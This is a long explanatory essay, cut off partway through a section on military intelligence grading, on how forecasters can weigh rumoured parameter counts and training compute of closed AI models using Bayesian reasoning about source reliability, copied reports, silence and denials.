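# Weighing unverified claims about closed AI models when forecasting

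## What developers withhold and how claims about it reach the public

A closed AI model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, because the developer keeps the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) private. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini are closed, and their developers seldom publish how large the models are or how much computation went into training them. People who forecast AI progress want those figures but mostly find unverified claims, which are statements that the developer has not confirmed and no outsider has established by measurement. These claims come from analysts, competitors, social media accounts and reporters citing unnamed sources, and forecasters have to decide how much each should count.

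OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but a forecaster cannot use that description to calculate how much more computation the model needed than earlier ones. A search does turn up a rumoured parameter count. On 10 August 2026, about three weeks before the release, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6! Rumored to Have 10 Trillion Parameters, Forced August Release* (2026) relayed claims about the model from an X account called ChrisGPT, under a headline that gave the rumoured size as 10 trillion parameters. A day later TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* repeated the figure as hearsay, in an article that also wrongly attributed Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to OpenAI. By 30 August, Internet Info Agency's *OpenAI's Next-Gen AI Model Astra Enters New Testing Phase* (2026) was presenting the rumour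 as an "estimated parameter count".

### Size and training compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest design, called "dense", every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many of the largest recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The active parameters, which are those that process any one token, can then be a small fraction of the total. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 71 billion active ones (about 3 percent), according to KV.by's *Alibaba представила ИИ-модель Qwen4-Max*. MiniMax-M4, which the Shanghai company MiniMax announced in December, has 2.74 trillion total and 66 billion active (about 2.4 percent), according to Gigazine's *総パラメーター数2兆7400億の巨大AIモデル「MiniMax-M4」が登場*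 (2026).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A standard rule connects it with size:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models, explains the factor of 6 in *Estimation*. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more, for a total of six. If the developer runs the same data through the model twice, the tokens count twice. In a mixture of experts, only the parameters in the active sub-networks count.

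Even if the rumour that Astra has 10 trillion parameters is exactly right, a forecaster can't narrow down its training compute without also knowing how many of them are active and how many tokens it was trained on. With an illustrative guess of 50 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if all 10 trillion parameters are active. If 10 trillion is the total and the active share is the same as in Qwen4-Max, it gives about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 34 times less.

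Forecasters can also estimate training compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached in practice. Epoch AI puts that fraction at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. A remark about the size of a cluster or the length of a training run is therefore also an indirect claim about training compute. Definitions of training compute differ too. Epoch AI records the compute for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column, while other sources may include it in their totals.

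### What developers disclose

The most systematic record is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For its third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine carried over unchanged. The scores on single topics are more useful here than the trend. This table gives the share of available points that six of the companies earned on the topics that matter to a forecaster:

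| Developer and model | Data properties | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 (open weights) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A company earns the point for basic model properties only if it discloses all of them: the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. A company that withholds only the size therefore scores zero, the same as one that discloses none of these properties. Size is usually the missing item. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, observes that providers almost always keep the total parameter count secret.

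Only IBM and the enterprise company Writer stated how much compute their final training runs used. Both work on a small scale for the industry. IBM put the whole cost of one Granite model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 to 8 million. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models with the highest compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclose least. For the systems forecasters care about most, even a ranking by compute therefore rests on outside estimates. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the index also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent in a year, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

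Later releases show little sign of a change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the article *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* lists parameter count, architecture and training details as undisclosed. Anthropic did outline where its data came from, naming public web pages and non-public material from third parties, paid contractors, users who had not opted out and its own internal operations. The outline omits the number of tokens. System cards, which developers issue about the testing of a new model, deal mainly with safety. In the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, one heading covers data and training, and most of the others concern biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. Developers do publish exact prices. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million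 input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, four fifths of what GPT-6 Astra had cost.

Developers give few reasons for withholding the rest. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding information on some indicators, though both were willing to describe how they protect their weights from theft. Among the companies that declined to take part, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The commercial motives are mostly outsiders' inferences. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that companies treat compute as a competitive advantage. Nikolić adds that size largely determines what a model costs to run, so customers who don't know the size can't work out the provider's costs.

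Even so, developers don't have to be secretive. Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max only through its own cloud and applications, but the model's size is public. Companies differ in how much they disclose, and Wan and colleagues conclude from this that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. That seems right but incomplete, since IBM, with a far smaller model, presumably gives away less by disclosing details than OpenAI would.

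### How claims arrive

Some claims come from people who could have observed the fact directly. Employees talk to reporters on condition of anonymity. The reporter knows who they are and can ask how they know, but readers don't know who the sources are and can't question them. Epoch AI bases its figure for GPT-4's training compute on secondhand reports about hardware and training time, passed on by people who did not observe the facts themselves, and gives the figure its least certain confidence label. Suppliers and partners, such as chipmakers and cloud companies, see orders, schedules and product catalogues. According to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới của OpenAI*, the open-source tool LiteLLM automatically added an entry for "claude-fable-5-5" in October 2026 after detecting the name in the catalogue of Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The entry was soon removed because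 Azure had not confirmed it.

Executives of rival companies speak under their own names, but they may be guessing or repeating a figure they heard from staff who changed employers, and they have an interest in how the competitor looks. When an executive describes his own company's models, the statement counts as confirmation from the developer. For example, the blogger alby13 (2026) records Elon Musk's announcement of 8 April that his company was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters. The announcement confirms only what was in training that day, because a model in training may change or never be released.

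Named outsiders include academics, bloggers and paid analysts. The better academics and bloggers show how they reached a number. Nikolić, for example, estimates a lower bound on a model's size from how well it continues famous texts. Paid analysts may keep their numbers for customers. The LifeArchitect page *GPT 6* gives the release date for free, but its entries for parameter count, data set size and total training time read "Available to Institutional clients," so nobody else can check them. The free part of the page also conflicts with the August rumour. It gives "Doug" as OpenAI's internal name for GPT-6 Astra itself, whereas Wallstreetcn described Doug as a separate, even larger model due by the end of the year, so at least one of them is wrong.

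Other claims rest on supposed leaks, where the evidence is a file or a screenshot. Strangers can examine this evidence directly, which gives it an advantage over testimony. Kiến Thức describes a set of files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that purported to be a snapshot of Anthropic's next Mythos model, taken during training. Anyone could regenerate the contents from the file names, so the supposed model weights were in all likelihood random numbers.

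Anonymous accounts are the hardest to grade. Wallstreetcn calls ChrisGPT an "AI insider reporter", but readers can't tell whether the person behind such an account has access to OpenAI, relays claims from someone who does, or is guessing. Once a news site picks up the post, the claim looks like journalism, but readers still need to grade its original source, which they often cannot find.

### What the claim is about

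The same source can deserve belief on one matter and none on another, because some facts are much easier to come by.

A model's existence is the easiest fact about it to learn. Many employees, testers and partners know of it, and names leak through the developer's own products. In the days up to 1 November, users of OpenAI's programming tool Codex noticed "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics, and a screenshot from one account showed it handling 19.8 percent of requests. OpenAI announced the model on 17 November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

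Developers can change their release plans, so a source who has seen the real schedule can still be wrong about the date. A missed date is therefore weaker evidence against a source than a false statement about the past. Claims about architecture have a different weakness, which is that they are easy to guess. Because so many large models are mixtures of experts, someone with no inside knowledge can say that the next one will be too and will probably be right.

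Size is harder to guess, and fewer people have reason to know it. It is also easy to garble, because people repeating a claim can leave out whether it refers to total or active parameters, or exactly which model it concerns. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released in 2026 up to 18 November, 14 of them from OpenAI. "GPT-6" alone could mean Astra, Sol or Luna, and there are also 6.1 and 6.2 versions. Claims about training compute are even less reliable, because outsiders seldom claim to have seen the total. They calculate it from separate claims about size and data, or from the number of chips and months of training, and any errors in those figures carry over into the result.

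### Confirmed, corroborated, unresolved, refuted

A claim is confirmed when the developer states it or somebody inspects the model directly. It is corroborated when further evidence supports it without confirming it. The existence of GPT-6.2 Astra was corroborated in early November, when users of several accounts had found the name, and confirmed two weeks later. Repeating a claim does not corroborate it. The Astra figure had no better support on 30 August than on 10 August, however many outlets had printed it by then.

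A claim is refuted when the developer's statement, an inspection or events contradict it. BestHub's *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?* presented GPT-6 as already on sale, with 5 to 6 trillion parameters and a price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra actually cost $10 and $50, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10. This refutes the article's prices but not its parameter count, though there seems to be little reason to rely on that figure.

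All other claims are unresolved, meaning that the evidence hasn't settled them, not that they have even odds of being true. "Claude Fable 5.5" was unresolved in mid-November. The Fable model whose price Willison quoted on the 17th was version 5.2, and the catalogue entry for 5.5 may have been a mistake, a discarded name or a reference to a model still to come.

A single report often contains several claims that need to be judged separately. The August item about Astra said that the model was GPT-6, that it would come out that month, and that it had 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI confirmed the name at launch. The release date was wrong by a few days, since the model came out on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The parameter count remains unresolved. Claims about names and dates tend to be resolved within weeks, while claims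 about size can stay open for as long as the developer doesn't comment. A leaker's public record therefore consists largely of names and dates, and is much weaker evidence of whether the same person knows a parameter count.

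## What probability theory says about one report and about several

A leaker who was right about a model's name may know nothing about its parameter count, so a forecaster has to ask how each report came about. In probability theory, this means comparing the chance that the source would make the claim if it were true with the chance that the source would make it if it were false. The larger the first chance is relative to the second, the more the report should count as evidence for the claim.

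### One report on a yes-or-no claim

Take a claim C, for example that a certain closed model is a mixture of experts, and a report R that says so. P(C | R) means the probability of C given that R has appeared. There are two ways to work out the probability that C is true and R also appears, and they have to agree:

P(R) × P(C | R) = P(C) × P(R | C)

The same holds for the case in which the claim is false:

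P(R) × P(not C | R) = P(not C) × P(R | not C)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(R), the overall chance of seeing such a report, which is hard to estimate. What remains is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the report, and the posterior odds are the forecaster's odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

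Suppose the forecaster starts with a probability of 0.3 that the claim is true, and thinks the source would make this report with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the posterior odds are 1.71 and the posterior probability is 1.71/2.71, or 0.63.

A source who speaks ten times less often, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, has the same ratio and takes the forecaster to the same 0.63. A report is useless if the source was equally likely to make it whether the claim was true or false. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann call such a source a randomizer, as if it flipped a coin to decide what to report. They point out that a consistent liar is much more useful, because anyone who knows that the source always lies can believe the opposite. An executive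 who disparages a competitor's model whatever its quality is closer to a randomizer than to a consistent liar.

A source's hit rate is easy to confuse with its likelihood ratio, but someone who mostly predicts the obvious can have an excellent hit rate and no inside knowledge. Suppose 60 percent of a leaker's claims turn out to be true. If a well-informed outsider would have given those claims a 50 percent chance beforehand, the leaker's reports have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the outsider would have given them a 10 percent chance, the ratio is 13.5.

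Secondhand claims need another pair of probabilities for each person who passes them on. Say an employee would tell a friend about C with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, a ratio of 18. The friend posts the claim with probability 0.7 after hearing it from the employee, and with probability 0.1 without having heard it, through a misunderstanding or plain invention. The post then appears with these probabilities:

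if C is true: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

if C is false: 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13

The ratio drops from 18 to 4.9. Even if the employee were infallible, it could not exceed 7, which is the friend's 0.7 divided by 0.1. As long as the friend has no other access to the facts, the ratio for a chain like this is never higher than the lowest ratio of any link in it. Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-4 relies on reports that came through such chains.

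### A second report, and copies of the first

Suppose a second source makes the same report, with the same probabilities as the first and independently of it. The forecaster multiplies the odds by 4 again, which raises them from 1.71 to 6.86 and the probability from 0.63 to 0.87.

That multiplication is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we fix whether the claim is true, learning that one source has reported it doesn't change the probability that the other will. Two good sources that meet this condition will still often agree, because both are tracking the same fact.

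Copying breaks the condition. Let c be the probability that the second source repeats the first without regard to the truth. Otherwise it makes its own inquiries and reports with probability p if the claim is true and q if it is false. Given that the first report exists, the second has this likelihood ratio:

[c + (1 − c) × p] / [c + (1 − c) × q]

With c = 0.8, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the top is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 and the bottom is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The ratio is 1.07, and the second report raises the probability only from 0.63 to 0.65. Other values of c give the following results:

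| Probability that the second source copies | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability of the claim after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A second report loses most of its value as evidence while the chance of copying is still low. A one-in-five chance that it copied the first cuts its ratio from 4 to less than 2, because an independent second report of a false claim is rare (0.1) and copying soon becomes the most likely reason for seeing one. Twenty reports, of which nineteen each had an 80 percent chance of copying the first, have a combined ratio of about 15, slightly less than the 16 for two independent reports.

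The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proved the general result in *Experts*, while asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is certain whether the opinion is true or false, so it has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, even though each follower is as accurate as the guru. Goldman's "non-discriminating reflector" might adopt only 40 percent of the guru's opinions, but if that figure is the same for true and false opinions, the agreement still adds nothing. A news site that picks up rumours according to how many readers they will attract fits this description well.

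Goldman says a second opinion can count as evidence in two ways. The second person may have reached it without relying on the first, as when a reporter confirms a parameter count with her own contact at a cloud company. Or the second person may have heard the first one's reasons, looked for flaws and been ready to reject them, as when an analyst hears the count and checks it against the model's speed. If that analyst would pass on 60 percent of true figures and 30 percent of false ones, his repetition has a likelihood ratio of 2, even though he got the figure from someone else.

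Some dispute that the burden of proof falls on those who claim independence. John Pollock, in a comment that Goldman reports, suggested that people who don't know how two experts' opinions are connected may treat them as unconnected until they learn otherwise. Goldman answered that people in one field are very often influenced by the same third party, even when neither has influenced the other. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects on different grounds, arguing that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the principle's failure matters for rumours in particular.

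Goldman's default seems safer for rumours about closed models. Few people know the size of an unreleased model and many outlets want to write about it, so several stories will usually come from one source. His critics are right that repetition can count as evidence, but it does so only if false claims are filtered out more often than true ones, and a forecaster needs a reason to think that this happens. Readers tend to miss the copying, partly because people who pass on a rumour leave out some of the people it came through. In the studies reported in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, participants who heard a claim introduced with "a friend told me" passed it on as coming from their own friend.

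### A reported number, and a source who may know nothing

So far the forecaster has known how reliable the source is. With an anonymous account, the reliability is uncertain, and the content of the report is evidence about how reliable the account is.

This example uses an invented model whose size nobody outside the developer knows. Forecasters tend to be wrong about sizes by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, so sizes here are base-10 logarithms of the parameter count, where 12 means 1 trillion and 13 means 10 trillion. The forecaster's prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 12.0 and standard deviation 0.4. Its median is 1 trillion parameters, and about two thirds of the probability lies between 0.4 and 2.5 trillion. An account then posts that the model has 5 trillion parameters, or 12.70 on this scale.

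The source is either informed or uninformed. An informed source reports the base-10 logarithm of the model's true size with a normal error of standard deviation 0.1, or a factor of about 1.26. An uninformed source draws the logarithm from a normal distribution with mean 12.5 and standard deviation 0.5, whatever the true size. That distribution is centred on 3.2 trillion, which assumes that people who make up numbers favour impressive ones.

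How likely is each kind of source to say 5 trillion? The answer is the height of the relevant bell curve at 12.70. For a curve with standard deviation s, at a point z standard deviations from the mean, the height is

exp(−z²/2) / (s × √(2π))

An informed source's report is uncertain because the size is unknown and the source can make errors. The variances add to 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41. The report is 1.70 standard deviations above the mean of 12.0, so its probability density is 0.23. If the source is uninformed, the report is 0.40 standard deviations from the mean of 12.5, and its density is 0.74. The likelihood ratio for "this source is informed" is 0.23/0.74, or 0.31.

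The forecaster's trust is the probability they assign to the source being informed. If trust was 0.5 before the post, the odds that the source is informed fall from 1 to 0.31, so trust falls to 0.24. If trust was 0.8, the odds fall from 4 to 1.25, so trust falls to 0.56.

The size estimate comes next. If the source is uninformed, the post says nothing about the model and the prior stands. If the source is informed, the forecaster averages the prior mean and the reported value, weighting each by one over its variance:

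(6.25 × 12.0 + 100 × 12.70) / 106.25 = 12.66

That is about 4.5 trillion, with a standard deviation of just under 0.1. The final distribution is a mixture of the two cases, weighted by the new level of trust. The median moves from 1 trillion to about 1.4 trillion if trust starts at 0.5, and to about 3.7 trillion if it starts at 0.8.

Those medians don't show that the distribution has two humps, a broad one around 1 trillion parameters and a narrow one around 4.5 trillion. The probability that the model exceeds 3 trillion parameters is often more useful than the median. It was 12 percent before the post and rises to 32 percent with a starting trust of 0.5, or 59 percent with 0.8.

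Running the same steps for other reported sizes shows how the content of a report affects the standing of its source:

| Reported size | Starting trust | Trust after the report | Median estimate after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.0 trillion |
| 5 trillion | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.0 trillion |
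| 5 trillion | 0.8 | 0.56 | 3.7 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.7 trillion |

The claim of 10 trillion moves the estimate less than the claim of 5 trillion does, because it is so far from what the forecaster expected that the source most likely has no knowledge of the real figure. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, by Collins, Hahn and colleagues, studies how the source affects belief in the message and how the message affects belief in the source.

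A surprising claim lowers trust in its source here only because uninformed people in the example often name large numbers. If their guesses instead clustered tightly around the conventional one, with mean 12.0 and standard deviation 0.2, almost none of them would say 5 trillion, and the same post would raise trust from 0.5 to 0.98. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of what people say about new models when they know nothing. If they tend to claim ever larger parameter counts, a report of a very large count is weak evidence. A report that a flagship model is smaller than its predecessor would be harder to dismiss as uninformed guessing.

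### When agreement is strong evidence

After one post, there was a 24 percent chance that the source knew anything. If a second account, also with a starting trust of 0.5 and no contact with the first, posts 5 trillion too, the chance that at least one of them knows something is 64 percent, and the median estimate rises from 1.4 to about 4.2 trillion. If the second account had just copied the first, the median would have stayed at 1.4 trillion. Independent agreement raises the estimate because two informed people would both post something close to the true figure, while two guessers could post very different ones.

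*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Olsson, 2025) quotes a 1946 passage in which the philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument. Lewis imagined witnesses who are individually rather unreliable but independently tell the same story. A false witness could tell any of a vast number of stories, so several false witnesses telling the same one would be like repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a huge lot.

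Lewis's point depends on how many wrong answers are available. Suppose each source has a 20 percent chance of knowing the answer and otherwise picks an answer at random. On a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a model is dense or a mixture of experts, one report raises the probability of the reported answer from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second independent report raises it to 0.69. On a question with 100 equally likely answers, such as which of 100 possible internal code names the model has, one report raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.21, and a second independent report raises it to 0.87. After two reports, the claim that started out far less plausible is more credible than the other. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

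Agreement between reports is weaker evidence when the number is round. Someone making up a parameter count is much more likely to say 5 or 10 trillion than 4.7 trillion, and even more likely to repeat a figure already going around. Two separate reports of 4.7 trillion would therefore be much stronger evidence than two of 5 trillion.

If independent reports are worthless individually, agreement among them adds no evidence. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that such agreement could establish a story even if no single witness had any credibility, but Olsson proved him wrong, at least on the usual definitions. The odds form shows why. If each report alone leaves the probability unchanged, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and if the reports are conditionally independent, the combined ratio is 1 × 1 = 1. Ten such reports from sources with no access to a developer therefore provide no more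 evidence than one, however well they agree. Michael Huemer, who had earlier published a similar refutation of BonJour, later proposed different definitions of independence and worthlessness under which the refutation fails. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that such proofs do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Olsson replies to Huemer that the usual definitions are the ones widely used elsewhere. A forecaster does not need to settle this dispute, because the proof does not apply to a source with even slight access, and a source with none is seldom worth considering.

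Independence is the harder condition to meet. It requires that sources neither confer nor draw inferences from the same fact. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate this with a murder case. One witness says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but they deserve little extra belief if the witnesses had a chance to confer. They deserve just as little if all three witnesses saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

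Analysts who never talk to one another often still produce estimates that aren't independent, because they infer them from the same evidence. Suppose three analysts each estimate that a model has about 5 trillion parameters, and all three reasoned from its published price per token. Their estimates rest on one piece of evidence, so if the developer set the price high for commercial reasons, all three will be too high.

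Two reports may share an odd detail because their sources learned the truth separately or because one copied the other. A shared mistake usually indicates copying, because two sources working separately would be unlikely to make the same error. For example, TMTPost's article on Astra attributed Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI. If another article gave the 10-trillion figure and made the same mistake, the two would almost certainly have a common origin. When the shared detail is correct or can't be checked, the forecaster has to look at how each source got it, by checking who published first, whether one cites the other, and whether each gives details that the other lacks.

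### Denial, "no comment" and silence

A source's silence can also be evidence, because it may be more probable under one hypothesis than the other. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, consulting a source has two possible outcomes, a report or no report. If the source reports with probability p when the claim is true and q when it is false, the likelihood ratio of silence is (1 − p)/(1 − q). For the source with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, that is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and a forecaster who started at 0.3 should go down to 0.22. For the source who seldom speaks, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, it is 0.96/0.99, or 0.97, so silence should barely change the forecast, even though a report from either source would be equally strong evidence.

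A story can therefore become less credible when other outlets fail to confirm it. Suppose a news outlet's exclusive about a model's size brings a forecaster's probability that the claim is true to 0.63. Five rival outlets then try to match the story. Each has a 0.2 probability of confirming it if it is true and a 0.02 probability of wrongly confirming it if it is false. After a month, none has. The likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.98)⁵, or about 0.36, which lowers the forecaster's probability to 0.38. This calculation holds only if all five outlets tried, and did so separately using their own contacts. An outlet that never looked into the story provides no evidence by not writing about it. If all five gave up because the same contact wouldn't talk, their failures count roughly as one.

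A developer's reaction to a claim can be handled in the same way, with illustrative probabilities for a company that sometimes corrects false stories. The last column starts from 0.63:

| Developer's reaction | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms it | 0.05 | 0 | no upper limit | 1 |
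| Denies it | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Says "no comment" or nothing | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.67 |

Each column of probabilities has to add up to 1, so a forecaster who would lower the estimate after a denial must raise it a little when no denial comes. The size of the increase depends on the company's habits. A company that never discusses model sizes says "no comment" with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the reply is not evidence either way. If a company usually tells reporters when they are about to print something wrong, its "no comment" is considerable evidence that the claim is true. Under either policy, ten weeks of silence adds little to what one week shows, because the silence results from a single decision not to comment.

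The wording of a denial matters too. A spokesperson who calls a story inaccurate without giving the real figure may be objecting to any part of it. OpenAI could truthfully have called the August item about GPT-6 Astra inaccurate just because the release date it gave was off by a few days. A company could also truthfully deny that it "has" a model of some size while the model is still in training.

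A company also takes less risk when it falsely denies a parameter count than when it falsely denies a release date, because anyone can check the date within weeks, while the true parameter count might never come out. All else equal, a forecaster should therefore update less on a denial about size than on a denial about a date.

### The objection that the probabilities are invented

Nobody has measured the 0.4 and the 0.1 in the first example, or the 0.8 for copying. A critic can fairly say that the arithmetic makes a guess look like a measurement, and that a forecaster who wants to believe a rumour will find probabilities to support it. Varying the inputs shows how serious the problem is. The table gives the probability of a claim after one report:

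| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 4 | Likelihood ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

These inputs are all reasonable for an anonymous report, but the results range from 0.18 to 0.89. A forecaster who gives 0.63 without the table therefore overstates how much they know. The informed-or-uninformed model is no less sensitive to its inputs, since raising the starting trust from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the median size from 1.4 to 3.7 trillion.

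However, the formula for copied reports never gives a ratio above 1/c, whatever the values of p and q. A second source with an 80 percent chance of copying therefore has a ratio of at most 1.25, even if its own inquiries are infallible, and can raise the 0.63 in the example to no more than 0.68. So a forecaster can be sure that a news site's story adds little if it was probably copied, even when very unsure how reliable the site's reporters are.

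It also helps to calculate the likelihood ratio needed to reach a given probability. If the prior probability is 0.3, a report makes the claim more likely than not when the source is more than about 2.33 times as likely to make the report if the claim is true as if it is false. Forecasters can often judge whether the ratio is above that threshold even when they can't estimate it exactly.

Forecasters who refuse to use numbers still make these assumptions. Treating three articles as three confirmations in effect sets the probability of copying to zero, and ignoring every anonymous report sets the likelihood ratio to 1. Writing the numbers down lets other people challenge them.

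Courts have the same difficulty with forensic experts, who may state the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, note that many texts explain how an expert should arrive at the ratio but few explain how a juror should use it. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) compares expert opinions given as a flat conclusion, a single ratio or a range of ratios, as well as ratios from several experts. It finds that validation data matter in all these formats for recipients who reason for themselves instead of deferring to the expert. A range shows more of the expert's uncertainty than a single number does, but both ends of the range are still opinion until they can be compared with cases whose answers are known.

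For claims about AI models, the comparable data would be past claims of the same kind from the same kind of source, including false ones that people have since forgotten. Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence about experts, because anybody may later be able to check a statement that only an expert can judge today. Outsiders may never be able to check parameter counts, so the range for a claim about size has to stay wide for longer.

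## Experiments on grading sources and counting repeated reports

Intelligence officers also have to judge reports they can't check, and they have had a scheme for grading them since the Second World War. Psychologists have studied how officers and analysts use it. Other researchers have studied whether people notice when several reports come from one source. By the formula for copied reports, such reports together count for little more than one.

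### A letter for the source and a number for the information

NATO's armed forces use the Admiralty code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed. Each report gets a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information.

The letter summarises the source's record. In a forum post, Dragos reproduces the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard, in which an A source is tried and trusted, and a B source has been successful in the past but leaves some doubt. An E source has proved unworthy of confidence. The number depends on how well the information fits with what the service already knows. A 1 means that another source has confirmed the information, and a 5 means that it contradicts earlier reports. F is for a source without a record, and 6 is for information that the officer can't compare with anything,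 so they aren't the lowest grades.

The grades are words, and forecasters need probabilities. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course to supply them. The captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day. The report carried either a letter or a number, and they gave the probability of an attack. The table shows their average answers, with the Army's wording of the time:

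| Source reliability | Average probability | Credibility of the information | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 0.86 | 1, confirmed by other sources | 0.93 |
| B, usually reliable | 0.73 | 2, probably true | 0.79 |
| C, fairly reliable | 0.57 | 3, possibly true | 0.61 |
| D, not usually reliable | 0.36 | 4, doubtfully true | 0.38 |
| E, unreliable | 0.18 | 5, improbable | 0.21 |
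| F, reliability cannot be judged | not asked | 6, truth cannot be judged | not asked |

The August rumour that GPT-6 Astra has 10 trillion parameters would probably get an F6. Few readers know the record of the X account behind it, and OpenAI has published no sizes for recent flagship models to compare the figure with. That grade is justified but unhelpful, since it leaves the forecaster's probability unchanged. Samet complained that F and 6 let an analyst easily avoid a difficult evaluation.

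### How officers and analysts use the grades

The Army's manual told officers to judge the source and the information separately, so they could give an A5 to an implausible report from a trusted source, or an E1 to a report from a bad source that others had confirmed. In practice, officers rarely gave such mixed grades. Samet cites a field exercise, described by Baker, McKendry and Mace in 1968, in which officers graded fewer than half of the reports they processed. Of the grades they gave, 87 percent were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 percent, so the grades did little to distinguish one report from another.

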